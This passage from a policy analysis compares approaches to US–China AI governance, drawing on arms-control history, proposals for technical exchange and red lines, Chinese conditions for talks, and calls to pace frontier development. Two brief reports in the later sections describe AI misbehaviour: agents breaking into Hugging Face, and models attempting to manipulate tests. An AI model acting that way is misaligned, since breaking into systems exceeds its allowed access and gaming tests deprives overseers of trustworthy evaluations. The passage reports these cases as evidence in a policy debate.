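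The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons completely but included no routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials voiced their suspicions the next year, so R Street goes too far when it writes that the countries that complied never saw this coming. But the officials could not prove their suspicions, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

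The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match to AI, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one use the same machines. But it is weak evidence that signing required a sacrifice. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because he saw little military use for them, so the convention took away almost nothing the United States still wanted. In 2001 Washington rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. AI companies could make the same objection.

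The US–Soviet missile agreement of 1972 limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. It did not limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile, and their totals rose by thousands during the decade. A cap on training compute could have a similar result if developers obeyed it but put more compute into uses it didn't cover. The 1987 missile treaty was easier to police because it banned a whole class of missile, so a single one was proof of a breach. Even so, the United States spent about five years accusing Russia of violating it before withdrawing, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

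Xi and Obama promised in 2015 that their governments would not steal trade secrets, after Washington had threatened sanctions. Checking the promise did not require counting anything, and victims could sometimes find evidence of theft in their own networks. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so it is unclear how much the promise achieved even before American officials said it had been broken. If the two countries pledged not to distil each other's models, a model's owner could likewise look for breaches by checking for suspicious requests. But if one of them broke a pledge not to train a dangerous model, there would be no victim to notice until someone used the model.

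These cases support R Street's warning about limits on things a rival can't see, but not its advice to sign nothing. Talking without results also has drawbacks. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accuses both presidents of choosing "ceremony over action" in September, and notes that the new hotline may amount to phone calls between Bessent and He Lifeng.

### Pressure first, agreement later

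McGuire would combine narrow safety talks with tighter chip controls now, and seek a serious agreement once the American lead had grown. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. In his view, the alternatives are to let China catch up and hope for the best, or to wait for an AI disaster that changes Chinese leaders' minds.

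His evidence about the strategists counts against his plan. If they think strong countries use arms control to keep weaker ones weak, an offer of limits from a country that has just doubled its lead would seem to confirm that view, and they might well conclude that China should catch up before it signs anything.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, then drop the threat in return for a deal that slows both countries. Japan's resentment of its 5:5:3 ratio under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gives their argument some support. The threat would help only if Beijing believed that Washington would drop it, and Beijing has little reason to believe that while US export controls keep growing.

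### Exchange without bargaining

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test for and reduce a short list of risks. These talks would not be a negotiation, since neither side would give anything up in return for what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They argue that each president already wanted to keep humans in charge, so the two governments had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

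Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other did, and share some of what it learned with the other. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan says, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. The approach doesn't require trust. American officials can't just assume that Chinese laboratories test for some danger, but they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about it.

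The two governments may already be taking parallel steps. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users, because its leaders fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. American officials restricted Anthropic's models partly because they feared that China could use them in the same way. If China goes ahead, its requirement will do more about dangerous open-weight models than anything the two presidents have agreed.

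Parallel steps are limited because each government does only what it already wants to do. They do not help a government that would slow down if its rival did too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus, while MacCarthy and Schonander would not aim even for shared norms. Sheehan's example also assumes that someone can measure a 25% gain in safety, which testers cannot yet do in any general way.

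### Red lines

Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks the dialogue could produce a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the next phase of talks cannot deliver this much. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Lewis said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines.

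Some Chinese scholars hold views closer to Triolo's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima understanding. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled hacking, and categories of critical infrastructure that both countries would protect.

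Rules like these avoid much of the measurement problem because they forbid an act, such as attacking a hospital's computers, rather than a level of ability, though someone still has to identify the attacker. Some of Triolo's subjects are also much harder to agree on than others. Both governments could immediately condemn terrorists' use of AI-designed germs, but a red line on model theft would reopen the quarrel over Moonshot.

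### Chinese conditions

According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University bases cooperation on three principles. First, exchanges should be reciprocal, and China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined. Second, the agenda should be bounded. Third, global AI governance should include developing countries so that it does not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

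Cai's bounded agenda is still fairly long and includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. Her exclusions are more contentious. She warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, but American officials worry about Chinese open-weight models and have just restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Both governments could therefore ask for a narrow agenda but disagree about what it should include.

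Other researchers at Cai's university, Fudan, would divide the work between forums. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) assigns crisis communication, misuse and military risks to the bilateral channel, and inclusive governance to multilateral bodies. The two governments could then set up a warning system without consulting other countries, but rules for frontier models might end up in forums where Washington refuses to negotiate them. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, takes a less egalitarian view than Cai. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to move the world towards an effective framework.

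Shortly before the New York talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions in a post. Negotiators should separate security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, which should submit to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits. That is generous, given how little the federal review requires of American companies. Reciprocity would also mean audits of Chinese companies.

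Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington plainly did the opposite with its November rule on rented chips. Xiao also faults Beijing, which by early September had not published a clear agenda of its own and was leaving Americans to shape many of the proposals.

### Slowing down on purpose

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the letter by mid-September. The letter did not specify how pacing would work.

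In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive proposes three steps for slowing AI development, though he does not insist on their order (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic countries would coordinate, and then they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allowed. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then, models have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

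Amodei's November plan is mostly about American law and would not need Beijing's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

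Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait stopped American progress completely, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The November plan partly addresses this because it would let government or licensed testers block a company's training as well as its releases. Critics can also point to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

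Neither government has shown interest in a joint slowdown. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks China's position may shift if its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei's terms would still be hard for Beijing to accept. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls, which Chinese officials would see as slowing down while behind and with fewer chips.

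Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries negotiate the conditions for slowing AI development rather than its pace. They would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that models do by themselves, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. If these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that verification can't be perfect and aims to deter cheating by making it risky and expensive.

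A government that thinks the danger is remote could sign such an agreement and expect to lose little, because it would doubt that it would ever have to slow down. But most of the warning signs would appear inside a company, just when it had the most to gain by not reporting them.

### If the other side keeps only part of the bargain

| Approach | What officials must measure | What they must verify | Trust needed | Result if the other side keeps only part |
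|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with nothing signed | nothing | nothing | very little | some useful information, some of it misleading |
| Narrow talks with tighter chip controls | the size of the American lead | where chips go | very little | the lead may grow, but agreement may be no closer |
| Technical exchange and parallel steps | specific dangers, with methods both can use | nothing | enough to share some methods | each country's own precautions still work |
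| Red lines and crisis rules | whether an act crossed a line | who carried it out | enough to believe an honest warning | fewer incidents, but some false reassurance |
| An American pacing law | when a model is much stronger | American companies' compliance | none between the governments | safer American models, perhaps a smaller lead |
| A joint slowdown or compute cap | thresholds that both accept and keep revising | both countries' chips and what they are doing | enough to admit inspectors | the country that complies loses ground and may not know it |

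A joint slowdown would reduce the danger most if both countries kept to it, but cheating on it would also do the most harm, especially under a compute cap as low as MIRI's. Secretly abandoning a parallel step would do much less harm. If China secretly stopped protecting its model weights, for example, American laboratories would still be right to protect theirs.

Some formal promises would also be worth keeping even if the other side broke them. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries commit to publishing their research on aligning models (making them do what people intend) and controlling them. If only Americans published, Chinese developers could still use the methods to make their models safer, including open-weight models used around the world. The promise would have to exclude work that also makes models much more capable, a distinction Sheehan draws with the 25%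 and 2% figures.

The two governments could pursue several of these approaches at once. An American pacing law would not interfere with technical exchange, and a crisis mechanism could begin with a few red lines. Tighter chip controls would hinder a joint slowdown, which would require China to declare its chips. The Institute for Progress recommends preparing verification and using the two governments' dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. Neither government would have to slow down yet, but if one changed its mind, they could reach an agreement faster.
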